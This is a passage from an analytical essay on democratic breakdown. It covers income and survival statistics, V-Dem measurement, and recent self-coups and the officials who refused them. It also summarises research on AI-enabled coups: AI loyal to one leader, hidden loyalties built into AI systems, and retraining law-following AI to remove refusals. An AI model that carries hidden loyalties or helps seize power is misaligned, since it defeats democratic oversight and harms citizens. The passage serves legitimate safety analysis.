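Income has been a much better guide to whether democracies survive. Rich countries are more often democratic, which could be because growth brings dictatorships down, or because democracies arise for many reasons but last only where people are fairly rich. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tried to separate these explanations using data on 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. They found little sign that growth reliably ended dictatorships, but a very strong relationship between income and the survival of democracies.

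| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| 2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| 4,001–7,000 | 341 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Over 7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, which had an income of $6,055 per person (roughly $18,000 in 2025 prices) in 1975, the year before its army took over. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above this level without a breakdown. Rich democracies also survived recessions. Democracies with incomes under $2,000 went through a combined 107 years without growth, and 12 of those years were followed by a collapse. Democracies with incomes over $7,000 also had 107 such years, and none collapsed.

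The exact threshold means little, because Przeworski and Limongi drew it at the highest income at which a democracy had failed, so there could be no failures above it. The 736 years are more informative, but they come from only 32 countries, most of them in Western Europe and the English-speaking world, and nearly all from the Cold War. Someone who thinks an external rival holds a democracy together could say that these countries had one throughout. (Most of them have also stayed democratic since 1991, which weakens the objection.)

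Przeworski and Limongi suggest that income protects democracy by making fighting less worthwhile. Each political group can accept its share of income under democracy or fight for all of it. In a rich country, the extra income matters less to the winner, and the damage from fighting takes longer to repair. More years of education also helped democracies survive, though income had a much stronger effect.

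Some economists doubt that high income protects democracies. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* finds that it neither brings about democracy nor prevents its breakdown. On this view, countries such as Sweden became both rich and democratic because of something much earlier in their history. In *Democracy, Development and the International System*, the political scientist Carles Boix defends the older view that development encourages transitions to democracy and makes democracies more stable. If Boix is wrong, becoming ten times richer through AI would not make a country's democracy any more stable.

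### Democracies that are safe and democracies that have been lucky

A democracy that has lasted 30 years may be secure, or it may simply not have met the crisis that would end it. Milan Svolik tried to tell these apart in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008). He treated existing democracies as a mixture of consolidated ones, which never break down, and others, which run some risk every year. In simplified form, the share of democracies that survive for $t$ years is

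$$S(t) = c + (1-c)(1-h)^t$$

where $c$ is the share that are consolidated and $h$ is the yearly risk for the rest.

Suppose half of all new democracies are consolidated and the other half are vulnerable, with a 5% chance of breaking down each year. After 20 years, 36% of the vulnerable ones are left, so a democracy that has lasted that long has a 74% chance of being consolidated. After 50 years the chance is 93%, and after 100 it is over 99%.

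Svolik found that economic development made a democracy more likely to consolidate, and that its type of executive and the type of dictatorship that preceded it also affected its chances. Among democracies that had not consolidated, only recessions affected when they fell. He concluded that many existing democracies are consolidated.

The example also shows why we should be careful about treating age as a cause of stability. In this calculation, no democracy becomes safer as it ages. Old democracies break down less often than young ones because the weak ones have already broken down. If the survivors are safe because they have an educated workforce or a professional army, they are safe only as long as they keep it. Svolik's model can't represent the loss of that safety, because it assumes that consolidation is permanent.

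### Hungary, Turkey and Thailand

Since 1990, some democracies have broken down, at least by some definitions, at incomes above Argentina's in 1975. Thailand's income was close to that threshold when its army seized power in 2006, and a little above it when the army did so again in 2014. Turkey's was well above it while Erdoğan was bringing the courts under his control. Hungary's was roughly twice the threshold in 2018, after adjusting for inflation.

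Hungary is the most important of these cases because it was a member of the European Union and had looked settled for years. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) is the latest annual survey from the V-Dem Institute, a research group in Gothenburg that asks several thousand experts to rate countries' political institutions. It describes Hungary as a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010 and an "electoral autocracy" since 2018, meaning that several parties compete but elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. Hungary's score has fallen by 0.451 since 2009, the most of any country now in decline from a stable starting point.

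Under a narrower definition, Hungary might still count as a democracy, because opposition parties kept competing and won Budapest in 2019. If democracy means that voters can remove their government, the only sure test is whether the government ever loses an election and leaves office. A government that does so must already have been removable. Poland's ruling party lost and left in 2023, after weakening the courts for eight years. V-Dem's rating for Hungary runs only to the end of 2025, so it does not reflect the election of April 2026.

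Turkey is harder to defend as a democracy. Its opposition won the big cities in 2019 and 2024, but in March 2025 the authorities jailed Istanbul's mayor, the president's strongest rival. Nobody disputes that Thailand's army overthrew elected governments. V-Dem still classes Thailand as an electoral autocracy, although Nord and colleagues think it is becoming more democratic.

None of the three had been continuously democratic for long. Hungary's democracy was 20 years old when Orbán took office, and the Turkish and Thai armies had repeatedly intervened in politics. India, by contrast, has held competitive elections since the early 1950s, apart from an emergency in the 1970s, but is still fairly poor. V-Dem now counts it as an electoral autocracy too, which many Indians would dispute.

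V-Dem classifies no country in Western Europe or North America as an autocracy, though it reports declines in Greece, Italy, Britain and the United States. The clearest cases of rich, established democracies ending date from 1940, when Germany occupied Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France. A country with decisive AI superiority would not be at risk of invasion, so its democracy would be safer in this one respect.

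The definition also affects which cause of breakdown appears most common. Treisman sorted past breakdowns by who caused them. When he counted every country that lost its "free" rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses political rights, incumbent leaders caused 76% of the losses and coups 23%. When he used a database that mainly measures whether elections are competitive, incumbents caused 39% and coups 51%. Part of the difference comes from the dates, since Freedom House's ratings begin only in 1972 and coups have become rarer. But a strict definition will also pick up erosion that a purely electoral one misses.

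### How great the danger is now

Optimists argue that most of the recent decline was to be expected, because many of the countries that became democratic after 1974 were poor and had new institutions. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, accepts that some backsliding has occurred but finds that the share of countries that are democracies is still close to its peak. In the 2021 version, he put that share at 52% in 2020, using V-Dem's definition. In V-Dem's latest count, the share has fallen a little further, to 87 of 179 countries, or 49%.

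Treisman also estimated how the risk of breakdown varies with a country's characteristics. In his results for the Polity dataset, which covers the period since the early nineteenth century, doubling income per person cuts the risk by about a third, and each extra percentage point of economic growth cuts it by about 8%. A long history of democracy also lowers the risk. He calls the risk extremely low for a country with America's income and history.

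An article on the political science site Good Authority, also using Polity's data, estimates that the yearly chance of a democratic breakdown in the United States peaked at almost one in 25 in the nineteenth century and was less than one in 3,000 by 2016. Compared with that 2016 figure, the risk was 78 times as high in Germany in 1932 and 203 times as high in Chile in 1972. Seventy-eight times one in 3,000 is 2.6%, so the model would have given German democracy at least a 97% chance of survival the year before Hitler destroyed it. One case does not show that the model is wrong, since unlikely things happen, but a model based only on a country's income, growth, history and neighbours will miss a lot.

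Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao argue similarly in *Why Democracies Survive* (2022). They admit troubling parallels with the 1920s and 1930s, but consider Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany "terribly exceptional" and therefore poor guides to what usually happens. In *The Danger is Real* (2022), Mounk replies that they are trying to revive a consensus that died long ago, without seriously examining current trends. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older theories of democratic stability and more attention to history would have given reason to expect backsliding even in the United States.

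Boese and colleagues (2021), whom von Knebel cites, counted 36 democratic breakdowns since the early 1990s and found that only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once a serious decline begins. They also found that richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but no more likely to recover once they had. This is a problem for anyone who relies on income to protect democracy, because a rich country that has already begun to decline may have lost most of that protection.

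Nord and colleagues find 44 countries undergoing what V-Dem calls autocratization, a sustained decline in democracy from any starting point. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 have already broken down. They conclude that a democracy in this position is more likely to break down than to survive.

The 54% covers only countries already in serious decline, so it is not the risk facing an ordinary democracy. A country joins the list when its electoral democracy score has dropped by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so one that slipped a little and recovered never appears. At the end of 2025 the world had 87 democracies, and 13 of them were on the list. The percentage also doesn't measure risk over a fixed period, because some of these declines began in 2008 or 2009 and others in 2023.

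The list also leaves out declines that have ended. The omission of South Korea, which defeated its president's attempt at martial law in 2024, raises the share of democracies that broke down, while the omission of Turkey, whose autocracy has stabilised, lowers it. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only this year or last and may still fail. Without them, the share that broke down is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

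Boese and colleagues counted 36 breakdowns over a little more than 25 years, when there were around 85 democracies at a time. A typical democracy therefore had roughly a 1.5% chance of breaking down each year. That average covers poor and new democracies as well as rich and old ones.

### What small yearly risks add up to

If the yearly chance of breakdown is $h$ and doesn't change, the chance of surviving for $T$ years is

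$$(1-h)^T$$

Small differences in $h$ matter little over a decade and a great deal over two centuries.

| Yearly risk | Where the figure comes from | 10 years | 50 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Poor democracies, 1950–90 | 56% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 2.4% | All democracies, 1950–90 | 78% | 30% | 1% |
| 1.5% | All democracies since the early 1990s, roughly | 86% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.4% | Highest rate that fits the 736 years fairly well | 96% | 82% | 45% |
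| 0.1% | Illustration | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.033% | United States in 2016, on the one-in-3,000 estimate | 99.7% | 98% | 94% |

If rich democracies had faced a 0.4% risk of breakdown every year, they would still have had about a one in 20 chance of getting through 736 years without one. Przeworski and Limongi's evidence therefore can't rule out an annual risk below about 0.4%. The estimate of one in 3,000 is lower because it also relies on a statistical model to extend the pattern from poorer and younger democracies to the United States. The difference hardly matters over ten years, but over 200 years American democracy would have a 94% chance of surviving if the annual risk were one in 3,000, and slightly less than even odds if it were 0.4%.

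A country with decisive AI superiority might keep it for two centuries, and its annual risk of democratic breakdown is unlikely to stay constant for that long. Suppose the risk stays at one in 3,000 for ten years and then AI raises it to 2%. The chance that the democracy survives 50 years falls from 98% to 44%, even though the first decade would have given no cause for alarm.

### Whether past rates would still apply

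Treisman warns that his forecasts hold only if past patterns continue. Even if a country is richer and has been democratic for longer than ever, AI might change whatever made wealth and a long democratic history protective.

By Treisman's estimates, becoming ten times richer would cut a country's risk of breakdown by about three-quarters. But the richer countries in his data usually had a large, skilled workforce whose cooperation employers and governments needed. Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil. A country that got most of its income from AI might have more in common with those six than with the rich democracies that never broke down.

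Education could lose some of its value in the same way. One reason Treisman gives for why development might protect democracy is that educated people with good connections and technical skills are better at watching their leaders and resisting them. AI might help people follow what their government was doing, but if nobody needed their work, they could still be less able to put pressure on it.

Przeworski and Limongi's explanation would only partly hold. There would still be less to gain from seizing everything, but the damage from a struggle would be a weaker deterrent. An economy that doubled every year could repair the damage quickly, and a government with automated forces might win before much occurred.

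Treisman found no tendency for democracy to break down more often in countries with more unequal pre-tax incomes, despite Acemoglu and Robinson's theory and von Knebel's worries about inequality. Breakdowns were slightly less common in those countries, though the difference could easily have been chance. Rich democracies have also survived industrial decline, mass unemployment and the arrival of television and nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that old democracies collapse as soon as conditions change. But none of those changes removed the government's need for most of its people.

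AI could also make it harder to recover from a breakdown. Argentina's generals gave up power in 1983, after losing a war with Britain over the Falkland Islands, and Przeworski and Limongi note that wars helped to bring democracy to many European countries as well. No one could defeat a country with decisive AI superiority. If $a$ is the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy and $h$ is the chance of the reverse, then in the long run a country spends this share of its time as a democracy:

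$$\frac{a}{a+h}$$

For countries with incomes above $5,000, Przeworski and Limongi's figures are 5.7% for $a$ and 0.23% for $h$, which gives a share of 96%. If better surveillance and policing reduced $a$ to 0.1%, the share would fall to 30%, even though democracies would break down no more often.

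## Officials and soldiers who refused to carry out self-coups

Elected leaders who try to seize or keep power unlawfully usually succeed. John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile a database of coups, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945, and that more than four in five had succeeded. Ordinary coups, in which somebody else removes the leader, succeed only about half the time. Chin and Wright say most failed self-coups fail when military commanders and party leaders turn against the attempt.

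A third of the attempts Chin and Wright counted came in the decade before they wrote. Bermeo had counted only one self-coup in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, so self-coups may have become more common since then. Chin and Wright also use a wide definition, which includes Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 election but leaves out changes that a legislature and the courts approve. In *Autocoups Redefined*, Zhu (2024) prefers a narrower definition that covers only leaders' attempts to extend their time in office.

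The success rate of self-coups probably understates how effective refusal is. Leaders tend to attempt a self-coup when they expect to succeed, and an attempt that ends because the generals refuse in private may never be recorded in a database.

### South Korea in December 2024

At about 10:30 pm on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, the decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control. South Korea's constitution lets a majority of the Assembly end martial law, so Yoon needed to stop its 300 members from voting. Police closed the Assembly's gates, and special forces flew in by helicopter and broke into its building.

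Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak didn't order his troops to do it. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the command that defends Seoul, testified that he received a similar order from his superior and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said that Yoon had told him to help round people up, and that he did nothing after hearing which politicians were on the list. Yoon has denied ordering anyone to remove or arrest legislators.

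Many others obeyed, at least at first. Yoon had put loyal men in important commands. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, credits opposition parties and civil society with defeating him. Legislators climbed over fences to get into the National Assembly, and crowds confronted the soldiers. *South Korea shook a presidential power grab* (Lee and Yang, 2024) reports that the soldiers were reluctant to attack them. Just after 1 am, the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that the attempt looked clumsy but came close to succeeding.

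When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly could vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. This is more convincing than crediting either group alone, because the members couldn't have voted if soldiers had emptied the chamber, and soldiers might have emptied it if no citizens had been outside. Memory of the 1980 killings in the city of Gwangju probably helped too. An opposition leader quoted in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) said that "May 1980 saved December 2024", referring to the month when troops enforcing martial law killed hundreds of people there.

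The courts have severely punished Yoon and the people who helped him. In February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Other sentences include 30 years for his defence minister and 12 and 10 years for two police chiefs (Koo, *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*). Former prime minister Han Duck-soo is serving 15 years, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). In a separate case, an appeals court on December 4, 2026 cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 for sending drones over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). Prosecutors also charged Kwak, whose troops had entered the building but left the members alone.

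### Brazil after the 2022 election

Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022. Over the following weeks he called the commanders of the armed forces to meetings at his official residence. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, told police that Bolsonaro had shown them a draft decree for a state of siege. The Buenos Aires Herald describes a later meeting at which the army and air force commanders asked the defence minister whether the text would stop Lula from taking office. The minister didn't answer, and the two commanders refused to consider the text.

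The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, said that the navy's commander, Almir Garnier, offered Bolsonaro his troops. Baptista also told police, in testimony quoted by the Daily Journal, that a coup attempt would possibly have taken place if Freire Gomes had agreed, and that Freire Gomes had warned he would have to arrest the president. Brasil de Fato's *Ex-comandantes de Exército e FAB confirmam golpismo de Bolsonaro* (2024) notes that the two men's accounts differ on the threat of arrest. In JURIST's *Former Brazil military officials say former president Bolsonaro called meetings* (2024), Freire Gomes says only that he warned Bolsonaro about the legal consequences.

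Bolsonaro never issued the decree. On January 8, 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential offices. Many had camped outside army bases for weeks, asking for a coup, but the army did not join them.

In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison and Garnier to 24. Congress later passed a law that would shorten the sentences. Lula vetoed it, and Congress overrode him in April 2026 by 49 votes to 24 in the Senate and 318 to 144 in the lower house. Experts quoted in Infobae's *En otra derrota para Lula, el Congreso de Brasil avaló la rebaja* (2026) thought Bolsonaro could leave closed prison within two to four years. He has been at home since March because of poor health. The Supreme Court suspended the law and on December 4 began voting on whether it is constitutional,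 with a deadline of December 15, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026). *Two Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Cuts* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the first two justices to vote supported the law.

### Peru in 1992 and 2022, and Tunisia in 2021

Two Peruvian presidents have attempted self-coups in the past 35 years. Before Alberto Fujimori closed Congress in April 1992, he and his intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, had placed officers they trusted in senior posts. Tanks surrounded Congress, soldiers confined its leaders to their homes, and the military command announced its support. Members of Congress met in secret, voted to remove Fujimori and swore in his vice-president, but the security forces ignored the vote. Most Peruvians approved of the self-coup, and Fujimori stayed in power until 2000.

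On December 7, 2022, Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, announced that he was dissolving Congress, which was about to vote on removing him. The head of the police later testified that Castillo had phoned and ordered him to close off Congress and arrest the attorney general, and that he didn't comply. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police jointly declared that they would not obey an unconstitutional act. Within about two hours, Congress had removed Castillo, and police had arrested him on his way to the Mexican embassy.

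Peru's Supreme Court sentenced Castillo in November 2025 to 11 years, five months and 15 days for conspiracy to commit rebellion. Prosecutors had asked for 34 years (Vanguard's *Peru's ousted 'president of the poor' gets 11-year sentence for coup bid* (2025)). A United Nations working group called his detention arbitrary and recommended his release, according to Muñoz's *Grupo de Trabajo de la ONU concluye que la detención de Pedro* (2026). The court accepted his appeal but had not set a hearing date by November 18, 2026, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026). The Rio Times' *Peru Court Reportedly May Void Coup Verdict* (2026) mentions an unconfirmed report that the judges might annul the conviction.

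In Tunisia, President Kais Saied suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister on July 25, 2021. Soldiers blocked the parliament building and turned the speaker away. Crowds celebrated, because many people blamed parliament for a poor economy and a badly managed pandemic. The following February, Saied dissolved the council that oversaw the judges, and police locked its offices. In March 2022, more than 100 members of parliament met online and voted to cancel his emergency measures. He dissolved parliament the same day. Saied is still president, and courts have given many of his opponents long prison sentences.

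### The United States after the 2020 election

Donald Trump's attempt to stay in office depended on civilian officials. On January 2, 2021, he asked Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, to "find" 11,780 votes, enough to reverse the result there. Raffensperger refused. Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official, had drafted a letter urging Georgia's legislature to reconsider the result, but his superiors would not send it. Trump considered putting Clark in charge of the department, then dropped the idea when officials warned him that most of its leadership would resign. Threats to resign had also led George W. Bush to change course in 2004. On January 6, Vice President Mike Pence refused to reject or delay the electoral votes.

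Nobody ordered the armed forces to intervene in the 2020 election, though some of Trump's advisers had wanted soldiers to seize voting machines. The army's leaders had said publicly that the army had no role in deciding the election. Judges rejected nearly all of the more than 60 lawsuits over the result. A crowd of Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol and delayed Congress for several hours. Congress then confirmed Joe Biden's victory, although 147 Republicans voted to reject some of the results.

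The House impeached Trump, but the Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict him, ten votes short of the required two-thirds. Federal prosecutors charged him in 2023. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that former presidents have broad immunity for official acts, and the prosecutors dropped the case after he won the 2024 election. On his first day back in office he pardoned or freed roughly 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol. A judge dismissed Georgia's case against him in November 2025.

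### Whether refusal made the difference

| Attempt | Soldiers, police and officials | Legislature | Crowds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | Complied | Voted to remove the president | Mostly supported him | Succeeded |
| Tunisia, 2021 | Complied | Voted to cancel his measures | Supported him at first | Succeeded |
| United States, 2020–21 | Key officials refused | Confirmed the result | Attacked the Capitol for him | Failed |
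| Peru, 2022 | Refused | Removed the president | Small role that day | Failed |
| Brazil, 2022 | Army and air force refused, navy offered help | Did not vote | Asked for a coup | Never launched |
| South Korea, 2024 | Deployed, but some refused key orders | Voted to end martial law | Opposed him | Failed |

Legislators voted against the president in both of the attempts that succeeded, so such votes are not enough on their own to stop a self-coup. Fujimori's opponents and Castillo's opponents voted in almost the same way, 30 years apart, but only Castillo's found police willing to act on the vote. Crowds openly opposed the leader on the day of the attempt in only one of the four failures. In the United States and Brazil, the crowds supported the leader.

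Courts mostly acted too late to affect the outcome, although American judges rejected the lawsuits before Congress counted the votes. Foreign pressure had some influence. The United States and the Organization of American States pushed Fujimori into electing a new Congress, but he kept the presidency and most of what he wanted. American officials warned Brazil's officers before the 2022 election that a coup would damage military ties, which may have made it easier for two of the three commanders to refuse. No one could give such a warning to a country with decisive AI superiority.

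Six cases, chosen partly because of how they ended, can't show how much refusal matters. The effect of refusal is also hard to separate from that of the other checks, because soldiers watch crowds and legislatures before deciding what to do. But in all four failed self-coups, someone whose cooperation the leader needed refused to give it, and in the two that succeeded, the people the leader needed went along.

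Soldiers and police who refuse to carry out a self-coup may still use force against citizens when a lawful government orders it. Peru's forces refused Castillo's unlawful order to close Congress. After his arrest, his supporters protested across rural Peru, and the same forces obeyed the lawful government that used them against citizens. At least 50 people died as the authorities put the protests down.

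### Backing the side that will win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh concludes that a coup is usually a coordination game. Officers want to avoid fighting each other and ending up on the losing side, so each tries to do what the others will do. Plotters seize broadcasting stations to convince everyone that they have already won. Singh contrasts this view with two others, which treat a coup as a battle won by the stronger side or as an election won by the side that most officers prefer. He studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants in Ghana.

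Singh wrote about coups by soldiers, but his theory helps explain why self-coups succeed so often. A president already commands the armed forces and can appear on television whenever he likes. Officers are used to obeying him and expect their colleagues to obey him too. For a self-coup to fail, something has to change that expectation quickly, as the joint statement did in Peru. According to The Brazilian Report (2024), Baptista recalled that Bolsonaro became "scared" when he saw how little military support he had.

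Expectations can change within days. On January 3, 2025, Yoon's presidential guards formed a human wall and stopped investigators from arresting him. Twelve days later, after their chief had resigned and a much larger police force had arrived, most of them stood aside.

Later punishments matter for the same reason. Suppose an officer cares only about his own safety. He expects to lose $F$ if he obeys and the self-coup fails, and $S$ if he refuses and it succeeds. If he thinks it will succeed with probability $p$, he obeys when

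$$p > \frac{F}{F+S}$$

If obeying a failed attempt means 20 years in prison and refusing a successful one means five, an officer who wants to minimize his time in prison will obey only if he thinks the president has more than an 80% chance of succeeding. If he expects a pardon after serving five years for obeying, the threshold falls to 50%. On this reasoning, South Korea's sentences make another attempt harder, while Brazil's new law and the American pardons make one easier. An appeals court in Seoul also made refusal a little safer in April 2026, when it ruled that officials need not follow unlawful instructions (The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*). The threat of prison isn't the only influence on this decision, since many officers also care whether an order is right.

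### How many people have to agree

The number of people a leader needs seems as if it should matter a great deal. If $N$ people all have to cooperate, and each does so independently with probability $q$, the chance that everyone does is

$$q^N$$

| Chance that each person complies | 5 people needed | 20 people needed | 100 people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

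On these figures, a self-coup that needs 100 people would almost certainly fail even if nine in ten were willing to help. That is hard to reconcile with a success rate above 80%. If a self-coup needed only 20 people, each would have to comply about 98.9% of the time for it to succeed 80% of the time.

The formula is misleading mainly because people's choices are not independent. Suppose that in 80% of attempts everybody thinks the president will win and obeys, and in the other 20% everybody thinks he will lose and refuses. Each person complies 80% of the time, but the chance that all 20 comply is also 80%, not the 1% that the formula gives. Extra people add little protection if they are all waiting to see what the others do, but much more if one of them is prepared to refuse early and in public, since the others may then follow.

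Leaders can also replace people who refuse. If a plan needs five officials, and half of the possible candidates for each job would help, there is only a 3% chance that the first five will all comply. If the president has time to try up to four candidates for each job, the chance of filling all five rises to 72%. Trump nearly replaced the head of the Justice Department this way, and lack of time was at least as important as any other reason he didn't. Yoon had spent longer choosing his commanders but gave them only a few hours, and he didn't choose the colonels and soldiers below them.

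### Replacing people with loyal AI

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone, which would allow a coup even in an established democracy. The new ruler could then replace his human allies as well. The paper is about AI far more capable than today's, widely deployed in governments and armies.

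They don't expect military AI to obey one leader by default, because the public and the armed forces would want it to follow the law, but they worry that this could change under pressure. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that barely checks whether his instructions are legal, and officials who resign in protest leave more vacancies for AI to fill.

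The report describes two other dangers. Someone who controls an AI company might build hidden loyalties into its systems, and those systems could pass the loyalties on to others they help design. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to make plans and gain power. Neither would require a head of state, although a president could benefit from both.

In the formula, loyal AI reduces $N$ and raises $q$ almost to 1. It also makes the remaining choices almost perfectly correlated, because robots running the same model are likely to respond to an order in the same way. Among a thousand human soldiers, a few might hesitate, argue or pretend not to have heard. Much of the resistance in Seoul came from soldiers who entered the building but did no more than they had to, and it is unclear why anyone would design a machine to behave like that.

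Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that rapid AI progress might make one country so dominant that a successful coup there could give its leaders control of the rest of the world. Chin and Wright think self-coups are rare in long-established democracies such as the United States because those countries have built up habits and institutions that support democracy. In a country that replaced its officials with machines, those habits would protect democracy only if the machines followed them too.

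### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If an AI system's response to an order depends on its training, people could train it to refuse. Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the person instructing them wants otherwise, unlike "AI henchmen" that would break the law for their employer. They think this is especially important for AI that does government work. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends similar rules, with outside testing and audits for hidden loyalties. A company can also decline to supply its AI for some uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

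Law-following AI might even be more reliable than people. A properly trained system would have no career or family to fear for, and it wouldn't need to wait, as officers do, to see what its colleagues would do. An order to drag elected members out of a legislature would also be about as clearly illegal as any order such a system would ever receive.

Other cases are less clear. Saied relied on an article of Tunisia's constitution that allowed the president to take exceptional measures but required parliament to stay in session, so most constitutional lawyers thought he had broken it. The court that should have settled the question did not exist, because politicians had never agreed on its judges. An AI system would have had to interpret the constitution itself or accept someone else's interpretation. If it had accepted the government's, it might have approved a great deal, as the US Justice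 Department's 2002 opinion on interrogation suggests. If it had waited for a court to rule, the self-coup might have been over before any ruling came.

Leaders can also get around law-following AI by changing the law. Erdoğan gained control over Turkey's judges through a referendum and an act of parliament, and AI that followed the law would have carried out both. Such AI would be much more useful against a sudden self-coup than against executive aggrandizement. It would also have done little for the protesters in Peru unless its rules forbade it to use unlawful force against them.

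Armed forces would object that an AI system too ready to refuse might fail in combat, and that an enemy might learn to make lawful orders look unlawful. There is also a democratic objection, because whoever writes the rules for refusing gains some power over an elected government, and that might be a company whose executives nobody voted for. Legislatures could write the rules instead, but they would need independent experts to check that developers had followed them, and a leader planning a self-coup would have a strong motive to keep those experts out.

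A government could also retrain its systems or switch to ones less likely to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards they suggest, though they think this would be harder once the safeguards worked well and had broad support. They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. This would restore some of the independence that the simple formula assumes. If a self-coup needed systems from three suppliers, and each independently had an even chance of obeying, the chance that all three would obey is one in eight. But if the same government wrote the specifications for all three, they might well obey together.

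## Measured democratic decline in the leading AI democracies, 2016 to 2026

V-Dem's experts recorded a larger fall in American democracy in 2025 than in any other year since 1789, even though there was no self-coup. They did so partly because they thought Congress had largely stopped checking the president. Democracy changed much less in most of the other countries likely to share in a democratic lead in AI.

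### How V-Dem turns opinions into a score

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index is based mostly on experts' opinions. V-Dem asks them to rate specific features of a country they know well, such as whether the government obeys court rulings, often on a scale from 0 to 4. Typically at least five experts rate each feature.

Some experts are stricter than others, and some are more reliable. V-Dem handles this with a statistical model. In simplified form, the probability that expert $r$ gives country $i$ a rating of $k$ or lower is

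$$\Pr(y_{ir} \le k) = \Phi(\gamma_{rk} - \beta_r z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the true level in that country and year, which nobody can observe directly. The threshold $\gamma_{rk}$ is higher for a stricter expert, $\beta_r$ measures how closely the expert's ratings follow the true level, and $\Phi$ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the result into a probability. The model estimates $z_i$, $\gamma_{rk}$ and $\beta_r$ together. It gives more weight to reliable experts and, according to The Preamble's *The Chart That Made My Stomach Drop*, accounts for each expert's confidence.

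Suppose one expert rates American congressional oversight at 4 in 2024 and 2 in 2025, while another rates it at 3 and then 1. They disagree about the level in both years but agree that it fell by two points. The model can adjust for the second expert's stricter ratings and still estimate a large drop. But it can't reliably distinguish a real drop from one that appears because both experts became stricter between the two years.

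V-Dem then combines the ratings into an electoral democracy index, $E$, which covers elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association, and a liberal component, $L$, which covers civil liberties and limits on the executive. The Liberal Democracy Index is

$$\text{LDI} = 0.25E^{1.585} + 0.25L + 0.5E^{1.585}L$$

The last term makes each part count for more when the other is strong, since good courts are less useful to people who can't remove their government. For the United States in 2025, $E$ was 0.74 and $L$ was 0.75, which gives about 0.575. V-Dem's published score is 0.57, and the difference is due to rounding.

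The model also gives each score a range. The United States' range is 0.51 to 0.62, and V-Dem puts the chance that the true value lies within it at 68%. Countries with scores in that range rank from 42nd to 63rd, so the US rank of 51st out of 179 is approximate. The range accounts for disagreement among the experts, but not for errors they all share.

### Eight democracies that matter for AI

The United States is the only democracy that could plausibly win decisive superiority soon. Seven others might belong to a winning alliance of the kind Amodei proposed. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, and France and Canada have companies that train their own large models. South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies chipmaking machines and materials. India has a huge number of software engineers and AI users. Israel designs chips and has used AI extensively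 in war.

| Country | LDI, 2025 | World rank | Electoral index | Liberal component | LDI compared with 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.94 | No clear change |
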